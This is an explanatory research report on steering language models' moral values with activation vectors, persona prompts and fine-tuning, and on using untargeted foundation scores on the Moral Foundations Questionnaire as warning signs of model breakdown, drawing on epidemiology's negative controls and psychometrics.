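# Untargeted values as warning signs of breakdown when a language model's values are steered

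## Moral foundations, value questionnaires and steering

Researchers have begun to measure how large language models answer questions about right and wrong, using questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. A model's scores on all the dimensions of such a questionnaire make up its value profile. Researchers can change this profile by adding a vector to the model's internal activations, instructing the model to answer as a particular character, or training it further on chosen examples. Each method targets a particular value, such as loyalty or care, but untargeted values often change too.

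*Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) describes an experiment that steered Gemma 4-E4B-it, a small Google model with downloadable weights, towards loyalty. On a scale from 6 to 36, the model's loyalty score rose from 24.2 to 29.9, but two untargeted scores fell, care from 34.7 to 27.0 and fairness from 34.7 to 26.9. The model may now put the group ahead of the individual, as a very loyal person might, or the intervention may have damaged its ability to answer, in which case the lower scores express no view. It is impossible to tell which from the scores alone. After steering, care and fairness were almost exactly at the averages of a Norwegian human sample (26.7 and 27.0), so anyone who checked only those two scores might have taken the change for an improvement.

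### Moral Foundations Theory and its questionnaires

Care, fairness and loyalty are terms from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. The theory holds that moral judgement rests on several sets of intuitions, available to people everywhere, which cultures weigh differently. It began with five:

- Care: intuitions against hurting other people, physically or emotionally.
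- Fairness: intuitions about equal treatment, cooperation and cheating.
- Loyalty: intuitions about standing by one's own group and competing with others.
- Authority: intuitions about deferring to legitimate authorities and defending traditions.
- Purity (some authors write "sanctity"): intuitions about avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination.

Moral foundations theory calls care and fairness, which protect individuals, the individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and purity, which hold groups together, the binding foundations. The answers of the 1,282 Norwegians whom Andersen and Dichas used for comparison fit this grouping. Care and fairness correlate at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations across the two groups are weaker, from 0.08 to 0.37, but still positive, so people who care more about loyalty do not, on the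 whole, care less about suffering.

Some psychologists reject the division into foundations and argue that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. If they are right, the five foundation scores all measure the same quantity, and it would not be surprising if they moved together. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the foundations inside 14 models and found a separable direction for each foundation, which they count as support for the pluralist view. Because the models learned only from text, this is evidence about how people write about morality. The separable directions still matter for steering, because a method meant to change only loyalty needs a distinct direction to target.

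The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Its older version, the MFQ-30, has thirty items, six for each foundation. For half of the items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their moral judgements, such as whether some people were treated differently from others. For the other half, they rate how much they agree or disagree with a statement. In the Norwegian version, each answer runs from 1 to 6 and a foundation's score is the sum of its six items, so scores range from 6 to 36. Two further items check whether the respondent is paying attention.

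In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues published the MFQ-2, a successor they developed with data from 25 populations. They split fairness into equality (the same treatment and outcomes for everyone) and proportionality (rewards according to contribution), which they insist are separate concerns, not two ends of one scale. The MFQ-2 therefore covers six foundations, with 36 items in total. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them from 1 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its items. One loyalty item, paraphrased, is about being upset when people feel no loyalty to their country. The researchers dropped the relevance questions because these had lowered the consistency of the scales and confused some researchers.

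Neither the theory nor the questionnaire is precise enough for every small change in score to be meaningful. Atari and colleagues report that the five-factor structure of the older version, the MFQ-30, fits human data less well than conventional standards require, and that items within a foundation often correlate only weakly with one another, particularly outside Western countries. Results from the two versions are also not directly comparable. For example, a study that targets loyalty has five untargeted values to watch with the MFQ-2 but four with the MFQ-30.

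Much of the research on models uses a different framework, the theory of basic values. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, arranges ten values in a circle: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. An action that serves one value tends to serve its neighbours, as with power and achievement. Values on opposite sides conflict. Openness to change (self-direction, stimulation) conflicts with conservation (security, conformity, tradition), and self-enhancement (power, achievement) conflicts with self-transcendence (universalism, benevolence). People can hold conflicting values, but they pursue them through different acts and at different times. A later revision by Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values*, places 19 narrower values on the same circle. Because the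 circle identifies opposites, it predicts which values should fall when another rises. Moral Foundations Theory only sorts its foundations into two groups, without claiming that one group must lose when the other gains.

### Activation steering, persona prompts and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the hidden activation. Each layer computes a result from this list and adds it to the list, and the running total is called the residual stream. Activation steering alters this total at a chosen layer while the model runs, without changing the model's weights.

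The direction of the change usually comes from a comparison. Researchers run the model on texts that express a value and on contrasting texts, record the activations h at the chosen layer, and subtract one mean from the other:

v = mean of h over texts expressing the value − mean of h over contrasting texts

Yu and colleagues used about 200 short scenarios for each foundation and contrasted them with scenarios for the other foundations, or with breaches of mere convention. Andersen and Dichas took the lightest version of the method, a single pair of sentences, one about loyalty and one about betrayal. While the model answers the questionnaire, the researchers add the vector to its activations:

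h' = h + αv

The coefficient α sets the strength of the intervention. A positive α pushes the model towards the value, and a negative α pushes it away. When steering works, the target value changes with α. Yu and colleagues found that the target's MFQ-2 score changed almost linearly with α in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. They chose the layer for each model by how well its scores tracked α, so these results reflect favourable conditions.

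A dose of 5 in one experiment is not necessarily equivalent to a dose of 5 in another, because studies scale and apply steering vectors differently. Andersen and Dichas multiplied the raw difference between two sentences and added it at every token. Yu and colleagues first scaled the vector to length one, added it only at the final token, and reported doses relative to the size of the activations. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) includes a factor that evens out differences between layers. Studies can therefore be compared on how a response changes as the dose rises, but rarely on the exact dose at which a change occurs.

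In persona prompting, the researcher puts a description of a character before the questionnaire, and the model answers as that character. Andersen and Dichas's personas include a person who cares deeply that nobody suffers needlessly and always places the individual above rules and group interests, and an adult Norwegian in a survey sample. Persona prompts need no access to the model's internals. A researcher can make the character more emphatic, but there is no coefficient to raise in even steps until the model fails.

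Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, provide an unusually clean example because they tried to change one value while holding the others fixed. They wrote 594 descriptions of ways a person might act on one of Schwartz's ten values and had three models rate each description from 1 to 6. For each target value, they replaced its ratings with 1, kept the model's own ratings for the other nine, and trained a copy of the model on the result. They trained a control copy the same way on the unaltered ratings, so that any difference between the two copies comes from the changed target ratings and not from training itself. On new survey questions, they then measured how far the target ratings dropped and how far the non-target ratings moved on average, whether up or down.

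Nie and colleagues also tested whether the new ratings carried over to verdicts on everyday quarrels posted to a Reddit forum, which are closer to conduct than survey answers are. For most values they did, though the extent varied considerably by model. For conformity, the survey ratings shifted but the verdicts did not shift with them in any of the three models. A questionnaire score can therefore change without a change in the judgements that the value ought to guide, which is a reason for caution about the phrase "change of values" even when the model has not broken down.

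*Model vs. User* (2026) points out that fine-tuning fixes the profile at training time, whereas the user can remove a vector or a prompt. Fine-tuning can also have side effects that have little to do with the training task. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares more than 200 fine-tuned models with their originals and finds shifts in safety-related behaviour even where the training task was not necessarily harmful. The shifts were uneven, and the average model became safer on copyright.

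### Three meanings of incoherence

Reports that steering made a model "incoherent" can refer to quite different failures. The most visible is garbled text, with repetition, broken grammar and sentences that make no point. Steering too strongly produces garbled text so reliably that Ong and colleagues first found the range of steering strengths that kept the text clean for each vector, then measured side effects only within that range. Researchers often track this failure with a coherence score, which is another model's rating of how clear and sensible the text is.

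A model can also write fluently but ignore the question. When asked for a number, two Norwegian models in the study by Andersen and Dichas replied with short passages of Norwegian prose. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, gave numbers, but mostly the same one regardless of the item. Its totals were close to the human averages, so without the attention checks it would have seemed to have typical Norwegian moral views.

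A value profile can also lose its structure. This report calls that flattening: the scores for care, loyalty, purity and the other foundations converge until they no longer distinguish one foundation from another. Flattening differs from having an unfamiliar structure. Two larger Qwen models rated purity far higher than Norwegians do, but they ranked the foundations in a definite order and passed the attention checks, at least with the answer scale in its usual order. Andersen and Dichas interpret their profiles as moral orderings that differ from the human one.

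These failures can occur separately, and the way researchers collect the answers makes it easy to miss one of them. Andersen and Dichas scored each item by averaging the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the steered model assigned to each, without having the model write anything. This method always returns a score, so even a model too damaged to finish a sentence would receive a complete profile. A model with a flat profile, meanwhile, might still write fluent paragraphs. A coherence score measures only the quality of the text, so a good one does not rule out breakdown, which here means losing the ability to give meaningful, repeatable answers that depend on what was asked.

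### Four explanations for an untargeted movement

When steering changes a value it didn't target, the model may be breaking down, or the change may be part of a real shift in its values. Breakdown is one of four possible explanations, and more than one may apply in the same experiment.

Spillover is a change in untargeted values that the known relations between values predict. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) describes such coordinated changes as a drawback of alignment that testing only the target value cannot reveal. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) treats them as a sign of quality, because a vector that has captured a value's meaning should raise that value's neighbours on Schwartz's circle and lower its opposites. In the loyalty case, authority and purity rose along with loyalty, as expected of binding foundations. Moral foundations theory did not predict the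 fall in care and fairness, and Norwegians who score high on loyalty also score slightly higher on both. There could still be a real trade-off, since correlations between people need not hold when a single model is steered.

A shared shift appears across many values or many steering vectors and has little to do with the chosen target. Ong and colleagues steered three models towards around fifty behaviours each and scored 67 behaviours every time. A single pattern, running roughly from terse to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. On a questionnaire, a similar shift might be a growing tendency to agree with any statement. That would raise all the scores, so it cannot fully explain cases where care and fairness scores fall.

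Some changes in a model's scores are measurement error. The order of the answer labels or the wording before the answer can shift scores with no steering at all. Ong and colleagues guarded against noise by testing each effect across 96 prompts and by steering in random directions. Random steering moved scores by only about 0.007 points on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. The loyalty result is less well protected against measurement error, because Andersen and Dichas ran each condition once and gave the steered models the answer scale in only one order. The drop of nearly eight points in care is large, but it is unknown how much of it would remain if the scale were reversed.

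Breakdown would produce a similar pattern for a different reason. If the vector weakens the link between an item's content and the answer, so that every answer drifts towards the same digit, scores that started above that digit will fall and scores that started below it will rise. Without steering, Gemma 4 scored near the top of the scale on care and fairness, and well below that on loyalty, authority and purity. A drift towards the upper middle of the scale would therefore lower the first two scores and raise the other three without any change in the model's values.

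## When an untargeted value can serve as an alarm

Spillover, a shared shift, measurement error and breakdown can all lower a model's care score after someone steers the model towards loyalty. The fall helps researchers tell these explanations apart only if they had some idea beforehand of how care would behave in a model that was still working properly. A sentinel is an untargeted value that researchers expect to stay still or move in a predictable way, so they treat any other behaviour as a possible sign of breakdown. Epidemiologists, psychometricians and management researchers have faced versions of this problem with people, and much of their reasoning applies to models.

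### Negative control outcomes

Epidemiologists often see an association between a treatment and an outcome without knowing whether the treatment caused it. One check is to repeat the analysis with a second outcome that the treatment cannot plausibly affect. If the second outcome also differs between the treated and the untreated, some bias must be affecting the comparison. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen popularised the term "negative control" for such checks in 2010. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) restate two conditions for these checks. The treatment must have no causal effect on the control outcome, and the control outcome must be open to the same biases as the outcome of interest.

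Most of this literature is about confounding, meaning hidden differences between people who take a treatment and people who don't. Steering experiments largely avoid confounding because researchers can ask the same model the same question with and without the vector. But the vector may change how the model fills in the questionnaire as well as the values it is supposed to measure.

The closest medical equivalent is detection bias. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) defines it for trials in which patients and doctors know who received the treatment. That knowledge can change how often people seek care or report symptoms. The treatment then affects the recorded outcome both by changing the true outcome and by changing how people detect it. The treatment can affect a good negative control outcome only through detection, so any effect on it reveals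 the bias.

Choosing the control is the hard part. One study found more diabetes among people who had started statins, possibly because they saw doctors and had tests more often. It used peptic ulcers as a control. Núñez and Matthews consider this reasonable for diabetes with symptoms, since ulcer patients also usually seek care because they feel ill, but poor for diabetes found only by screening. Another study, of high blood potassium, used bone fractures as a control. Potassium problems usually show up only in a blood test, whereas a fracture sends people to hospital whether or not anyone is monitoring them, so the fracture rate could stay the same no matter how biased the potassium results were. Núñez and Matthews suggest using another laboratory value instead, such as cholesterol.

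A quiz on capital cities could miss a breakdown caused by steering. A loyalty vector has no obvious reason to change the quiz answers, but the model gives them in words rather than on a six-point scale, so it might pass the quiz even if its questionnaire answers had lost all meaning. *Negative controls for bias detection within exposure-anchored self-controlled designs* recommends a control outcome that shares all the causal links of the main outcome except the direct effect of the exposure, and that also matches it in timing. For steering, this means measuring the untargeted value at the same steering strength and with the same prompt format as the target.

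Epidemiologists also use negative control exposures, which are treatments that cannot cause the outcome. Ong and colleagues tested random steering directions, which serve the same purpose because they disturb the activations without representing any chosen behaviour.

### Discriminant validity

A true negative control outcome doesn't change unless there is bias. One moral foundation is unlikely to meet that standard for another, because Norwegians' scores on all five correlate positively. Psychometrics has a less strict standard, called discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test should agree with other measures of the same trait and also be distinguishable from tests of different traits. The second requirement is discriminant validity, which allows traits to be related but fails a test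 that correlates too highly with tests it was designed to differ from.

Campbell and Fiske treated every test as a combination of a trait and a method, because a score depends on the form of a question as well as its content. In data on schoolchildren from the 1930s, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association measure of the same trait. The higher correlation therefore looks more like evidence that classmates gave the children they liked high marks for everything than evidence that courteous children are honest.

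The five foundation scores measure five traits with one method, a questionnaire. If they all rise under steering, the vector may have strengthened five values or one habit of answering, and we cannot tell which from the questionnaire alone. Campbell and Fiske concluded that separating the effects of trait and method requires measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. A steering experiment could do this by measuring loyalty and care with both a questionnaire and verdicts on everyday quarrels, which Nie and colleagues used as their second measure of Schwartz's values. If care fell on both measures, a problem with the rating scale would be a less likely cause.

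The same standard applies to the vector, since a loyalty vector should move loyalty more than it moves other values. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, test this by comparing each vector with one built for a competing target. How much more a vector should move its target than other values is a matter of judgement. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of correlations has no principled threshold for a violation.

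### Alpha, beta and gamma change

A score can also move in the predicted direction for the wrong reason. Management researchers met this problem when they gave employees the same questionnaire before and after a workplace programme. In 1976 Golembiewski, Billingsley and Yeager distinguished three kinds of change, which Bedeian, Armenakis and Gibson (1980), in *The Measurement and Control of Beta Change*, define as follows:

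- Alpha change is real change. The respondent's scale and understanding of the concept are the same as before, and the rating differs because the behaviour differs.
- Beta change is a recalibration of the scale. The respondent gives a 3 to behaviour that would have earned a 2 before.
- Gamma change is a redefinition of the concept. After a course on leadership, for example, "peer leadership" may mean something new to the respondent.

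If a model is steered with a loyalty vector, alpha change would mean the model gives loyalty more weight. Beta change would mean it gives everything higher scores, and gamma change would mean it has started to interpret "loyalty" as, say, obedience to the state. Gamma change isn't necessarily a failure, and some programmes aim for it, but it means the scores from before and after can't be compared.

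Bedeian and colleagues proposed a check for beta change. Respondents rate how things are and also how they would like things to be. The programme can change the first rating, but the second should stay the same unless the respondent's scale or concept has changed. The researcher then fits a line to each person's ideal ratings:

later rating = a + b × earlier rating

If a is close to 0 and b is close to 1, the scale has not changed. If b is close to 1 but a is not close to 0, every rating has shifted by the same amount. Any other b means the respondent has stretched or compressed the scale. A weak correlation between earlier and later ratings is worse, because it suggests the respondent understood the items differently the second time, or that someone administered or scored the questionnaire wrongly.

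A researcher could fit the same line to a steered model's answers on untargeted items, using its unsteered answers as the earlier ratings. A positive intercept a with a slope b near 1 would suggest a general tendency to agree. A slope near 0 would mean flattening, with every item getting nearly the same answer regardless of its unsteered answer. Untargeted items are an imperfect substitute for ideal ratings, though, because spillover can move them.

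In the loyalty experiment on Gemma 4, loyalty went from about ten points below care to almost three points above it. A drift towards the upper middle of the scale cannot explain this, because any recalibration with a positive b leaves the foundation scores in their original order. The vector must have had a more specific effect on loyalty. It may have changed the model's values, or the model may simply have begun to give high numbers to any item with words about groups and betrayal.

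### Four conditions for a good sentinel

These ideas suggest four conditions for choosing a sentinel:

1. Steering the target should cause little spillover into it. Schwartz's circle offers some guidance, because a value about a quarter of the way round from the target is neither its neighbour nor its opposite. For achievement, security is roughly in that position.
2. It should be exposed to the same failure as the target, which in practice means the same answer scale, scoring method, prompt format and dose.
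3. Its score should be reliable. If reversing the answer scale moves an unsteered model's care score by five points, a five-point fall under steering is no alarm.
4. It should have room to move in both directions.

The fourth condition is easy to overlook. *The Measurement of Change as the Study of the Rate of Change* warns that equal changes in a test score do not mean equal changes in the underlying ability or attitude, and that the problem is most obvious near the top and bottom of the scale. Gemma 4's care score started just 1.3 points below the maximum, so almost any noticeable disturbance would have appeared as a fall. The direction of the change is therefore less informative than if care had started near the middle of the scale.

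The first two conditions conflict. A sentinel that uses the same scale as the target, with similar wording and a similar representation inside the model, tends to fail when the target fails, but it is also more likely to respond when steering works. Authority, for example, appears on the same questionnaire as loyalty and should suffer from the same faults, but both are binding foundations, so authority may well rise with loyalty in a sound model. The capital-cities quiz should stay stable when steering works, but it may also miss faults that affect the loyalty score. Epidemiologists face the same trade-off, and Bots and colleagues acknowledge that a control that perfectly meets both of their conditions is difficult to find. Researchers also cannot directly test whether two outcomes share their biases.

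The way networks store information also gives a reason to expect some spillover. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. Some feature directions must then overlap, so a readout of one feature also picks up others. If a later part of the model reads care along a direction w, adding a loyalty vector v at dose α changes that reading by α(v · w), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. The clearest demonstrations of overlap come from toy models, and a trained model may not read moral values so simply. But if it does so even roughly, steering will rarely leave an untargeted value completely unchanged, and spillover will grow with the dose.

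The attention checks in the MFQ-30 come closest to meeting both conditions. One asks whether being good at maths is relevant to judging right and wrong, and the other whether it is better to do good than bad. Greater loyalty shouldn't change either answer, and the model answers both on the same scale as the moral items. But there are only two checks, and they are so easy that a model could pass both even after it stopped distinguishing care from purity.

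A more practical approach is to accept some spillover and predict it. The quantity to watch is then how far the sentinel departs from the prediction:

surprise = (observed change − predicted change) / usual variation between repeated runs

Closely related values can therefore serve as sentinels. A steep fall in authority under loyalty steering would be surprising, but a moderate rise would not. Researchers have to write down the prediction before they see the results, because almost any change can be explained afterwards. Bots and colleagues likewise advise researchers to decide in advance what they will count as a null result. They cite a review of 184 epidemiology papers with negative controls, of which 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were trying to address and only 4.3% explained why the control should share it.

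### How much a movement should change the probability of breakdown

An example with invented numbers shows why the prediction matters. Suppose 20% of steering runs at a certain dose end in breakdown. The sentinel moves in 90% of the broken runs, but spillover and noise also move it in 40% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 runs, it moves in 180 of the 200 broken runs and 320 of the 800 sound ones. Only 180 of the 500 runs in which it moves are broken, so seeing it move raises the probability of breakdown from 20% to just 36%.

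Now suppose that the researcher counts only movements against the predicted pattern, and that these occur in 70% of broken runs and 5% of sound ones. That gives 140 broken runs and 40 sound runs, and the probability of breakdown rises to 78%. This second alarm misses more breakdowns than the first, but it is much better evidence when it goes off. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates:

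odds of breakdown after = odds before × (rate in broken runs / rate in sound runs)

The ratio is 2.25 for any movement and 14 for a movement against the pattern.

The remaining movements follow the predicted pattern. They occur in 40 broken runs and 280 sound runs, so the probability of breakdown after seeing one is about 13%, slightly lower than before the test. An alarm that goes off at any movement doesn't distinguish these movements from the ones that suggest breakdown. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities.

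| What the sentinel does | Breakdown 5% likely beforehand | 20% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves in any direction | 11% | 36% | 69% |
| Moves against the predicted pattern | 42% | 78% | 93% |
| Moves with the predicted pattern | 3% | 13% | 36% |
| Does not move | 1% | 4% | 14% |

The starting probability of breakdown matters because breakdown is presumably rarer at low steering doses. If that probability is 5%, breakdown is still less likely than not even after an untargeted value moves against the pattern.

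The 5% is the least certain number in the example. It depends on researchers knowing how values move together in a sound model, but most of their predictions come from studies of people. If sound models violated the human pattern in 30% of runs, a movement against it would raise the probability of breakdown to 37%, hardly more than a movement in any direction would. A pattern's usefulness as an alarm therefore depends on how often working interventions break it, which researchers have to measure in models.

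Watching several sentinels helps less when they tend to move together. In the example, if two independent sentinels both moved, the probability would rise to 56%. If care and fairness always fell together, the second fall would add nothing and the probability would stay at 36%. Real cases fall between these extremes, but care and fairness are probably far from independent, since they correlate in people and share a method. Bots and colleagues are unsure whether several negative controls are better than one. Controls that disagree are hard to interpret, and averaging them can suggest no bias even where individual controls point to some. The researchers mention ranking the controls in advance by how well each is likely to meet the assumptions.

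### When the sentinel stays still

In the example, a sentinel that does not move lowers the probability of breakdown from 20% to 4%. This is reassuring only because the example assumes the sentinel moves in 90% of breakdowns. If it moved in half of them, the probability would fall only to 17%.

*Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) gives several reasons for caution about null results in epidemiology. No finite sample can prove that an effect is exactly zero. A small bias in the control can accompany a large one in the outcome of interest, and two biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Effects could also cancel out under loyalty steering if spillover pushed authority up while a drift towards the middle of the scale pulled it down.

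A sentinel may also miss a breakdown if its starting score is close to the score the broken model produces. Suppose a vector damaged Gemma 4 so badly that it answered 4 to every item. Each foundation's six answers would add up to 24. Care would fall by more than ten points, but loyalty, which stood at 24.2 before steering, would barely change. A researcher using loyalty as the only sentinel would miss the damage. Using sentinels with different starting scores reduces this risk, because at least one score must change if all the answers converge on one number.

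Stable scores on untargeted values are least informative when the model, like Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, was not responding to the questions to begin with, because its scores might not change under many interventions. Bots and colleagues note that negative controls can be poor at detecting biases that push estimates towards no effect, and that positive controls, where researchers know there should be an effect, may work better. For a questionnaire, a positive control could be an item reworded to mean its opposite. If the model agrees just as strongly with both versions, stable scores on untargeted values are no evidence that it is working.

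## Reading a moral profile from a model, and when the reading is empty

Researchers have been giving moral questionnaires to language models for several years. In 2024 Abdulhai and colleagues gave the English MFQ-30 to two older models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, compared the scores with those of people in the United States, and looked for prompts that would shift the models' scores. Using care or purity as a sentinel also requires turning a model's output into a number. This takes several steps, and they can produce a believable profile even when the model isn't answering the questions.

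### From six digits to a foundation score

*QSTN* (2025), which presents software for running questionnaires on language models, sorts the ways of getting a closed answer into three groups. Researchers can let the model write freely and classify the text afterwards, force it to choose one of the listed options, or read the probability it assigns to each option without having it write anything. Andersen and Dichas first asked for a number in text. When some of their models failed to give usable ones, they switched to probabilities. Their procedure runs as follows:

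1. Open a new conversation that contains the instructions, one item and its six-point scale. The model has no record of its answers to other items.
2. End the prompt with "Svar:", Norwegian for "Answer:", so that a digit is the natural next token.
3. Take the model's raw scores z for the tokens 1 to 6, ignore every other token, and rescale the six so that they add up to 1: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₆)).
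4. Average the digits, weighted by these probabilities.
5. Add up the six items of each foundation.

Suppose a loyalty item produces these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Digit × probability | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The bottom row adds up to the item's score, 4.58. If the other five loyalty items score 5.10, 3.90, 4.40, 5.30 and 4.20, the six add up to a loyalty score of 27.48. The method involves no sampling, so the same prompt always gives the same score and one run per item is enough.

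Step 3 discards important information about how much of the model's total probability was on the six digits. In the example, the digits might have held 98% before rescaling, or they might have held 2%, with the other 98% on words that begin a sentence, and the score would be 4.58 either way. This is how the Norwegian models that replied in prose could still receive complete profiles.

The averaging in step 4 also loses information. An item scores 3.5 whether the model spreads its probability evenly over all six digits, splits it evenly between 3 and 4, or puts half on 1 and half on 6. The average hides the last case, which is polarisation. A study looking for breakdown would do well to report the total probability on the six digits, and how it is spread across them, next to each score.

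### Six models and two attention items

Andersen and Dichas tested six models with downloadable weights: Gemma 4-E4B-it, three Qwen models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and two NorMistral models specialised for Norwegian. They compared the models with 1,282 Norwegians from a web panel, a group slightly more educated than the general population.

The two attention items decide which profiles count. A respondent passes by answering 3 or lower on the maths item and 4 or higher on the item about doing good or bad. For a model, the chance of passing comes straight from the digit probabilities:

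chance of passing = P(maths item ≤ 3) × P(good-or-bad item ≥ 4)

A model that always repeats the same digit cannot pass, because one answer has to be low and the other high. A model that spread its probability evenly across the possible answers would pass 25% of the time. Andersen and Dichas used the Norwegians' pass rate, 92.2%, as the threshold for the models. The exact threshold hardly matters, because no model's pass rate fell between 37.2% and 93.8% in any condition with one item per prompt.

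| Model | Check, normal scale | Check, reversed scale | d², normal scale | d², reversed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4-E4B-it | passes | passes | 5.42 | 2.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | passes | passes | 8.98 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | passes (99%) | fails (about 30%) | 11.59 | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | fails | fails | – | – |
| NorMistral-7B | fails | fails | – | – |
| NorMistral-11B-Thinking | fails | fails | – | – |

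The last two columns give the squared Mahalanobis distance between a model's five scores x and the Norwegian averages μ:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here Σ holds the variances and covariances of the human scores. A departure from the human average counts for less in directions where people vary more, such as care and fairness rising together. A respondent exactly at the average scores 0.

The three failing models had profiles close to the human average on every foundation. However, a respondent who answered 4 to every question without reading it would score 24 on each foundation, which is within one standard deviation of the Norwegian average on all five. Calculated from the published averages, standard deviations and correlations, this respondent's d² is about 2.0, which is closer to the Norwegian average than any model that passed the check, in either scale order. Movement towards the human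 average is therefore poor evidence that an intervention has improved a model, since flattening would also produce it.

Andersen and Dichas attribute Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's near-human totals to its tendency to answer 5, which they call the midpoint of the scale. But the midpoint is 3.5, and answering 5 every time would give a total of 30 on every foundation, well above the Norwegians' totals. The weighted average probably lowered the model's totals by including the lower digits.

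### Reversing the scale

Researchers can check whether a model's answers depend on the answer labels by reversing the scale, so that 1 is the strongest agreement, and converting each answer d back to 7 − d. A model that follows the labels gets the same score both ways. Qwen3-8B passed the attention check 99% of the time with the normal scale and about 30% with the reversed one, and Andersen and Dichas conclude that its answers depended on the position of the digit. That seems roughly right, though a model that ignored the labels would have given the same digits on both scales and failed the reversed check almost every time. Qwen3-8B's 30% is a little above what evenly spread guesses would give, so the labels may have had some influence.

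Scores differed between the two scale orders even for the two models that passed both ways. Gemma 4 scored 34.7 on care with the normal scale and averaged 33.0 over both orders, so its reversed score was about 31.3. Reversing the scale therefore moved care by about 3.4 points without any steering. The loyalty vector lowered it by 7.7, more than twice as much, so scale order alone is unlikely to explain the fall. This comparison assumes that steering doesn't make the model more sensitive to scale order. A reversed run under steering would have tested that assumption.

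Nothing shows which order gives the more accurate result, so Andersen and Dichas report the midpoint of the two results for models that pass in both orders. The midpoint removes a bias towards high or low digits if the bias is equally strong in both orders, which they acknowledge may not be the case.

The problem is widespread. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models the MFQ and two tests of prejudice, and took the answers from the models' text instead of probabilities. When they reversed the options, the four Gemma 3 models kept only 47% to 69% of their MFQ answers, and Llama 3.1 8B kept 40%. Even a shift from 5 to 4 counts as a change, so foundation averages may have moved less than these figures suggest. Rewording the items had less effect, and most models stayed within the range of 144 people who answered both versions.

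### The words before the answer

Without the prompt ending "Svar:", NorMistral-7B answered 1 almost every time. Andersen and Dichas tried four endings, including the Norwegian for "My answer is:" and "Number:", and compared how the five foundations ranked under each. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement, was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and 0.76 for NorMistral-7B. The totals did shift with the ending, so changing the wording between baseline and steered runs can shift any sentinel even if steering has no effect on it.

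Both models in that test failed the attention check. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct ranked the foundations almost identically under all four endings, though there was no sign that it was answering the questions. A repeatable profile may therefore reflect only a consistent reaction to the words in the items.

Researchers also dispute whether to read probabilities at all. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the answer that instruction-tuned models went on to write, and found that the two often differed, especially on sensitive topics where the model might refuse. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, ran the largest comparison, with 32 million simulated answers from ten models to surveys of political attitudes. They varied how each question listed its options, including the order, and measured agreement between the versions using Fleiss's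 kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.32 in the largest models for the method closest to the Norwegian one, which reads probabilities after a fixed answer phrase, compared with 0.74 when the model was forced to write one of the options.

Those models were predicting how particular people would answer. Three of the four surveys asked only about vote choice, where the options have no natural order. Ahnert and colleagues also compared the single most probable option, which can flip when two options are nearly tied, whereas a weighted average would barely change. The gap is still large enough that a sentinel's movement is worth checking with written answers. Using a small model doesn't avoid the problem, because below 3 billion parameters each method's own results agreed poorly with one another.

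### Looking for moral directions inside the model

Researchers can avoid the questionnaire entirely by looking at hidden activations. Yu and colleagues built a vector for each foundation from short scenarios, as described earlier, and then used the vectors to measure instead of to steer. They fed each model Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled with a single foundation, recorded the activation h at the last token, and projected it onto the foundation's vector v, scaled to length one:

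s = v · h

A high s for loyalty means the activation lies far along the direction that separated loyalty scenarios from breaches of mere convention. The Reddit posts were not used to build the vectors, so if loyalty posts score higher than posts with no moral content, the direction generalizes from one-sentence scenarios to ordinary writing.

Yu and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups of posts with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. They divided it by the spread within the groups so that they could compare models. In the seven base models, which had not yet had instruction tuning, the gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations across all 35 combinations of model and foundation.

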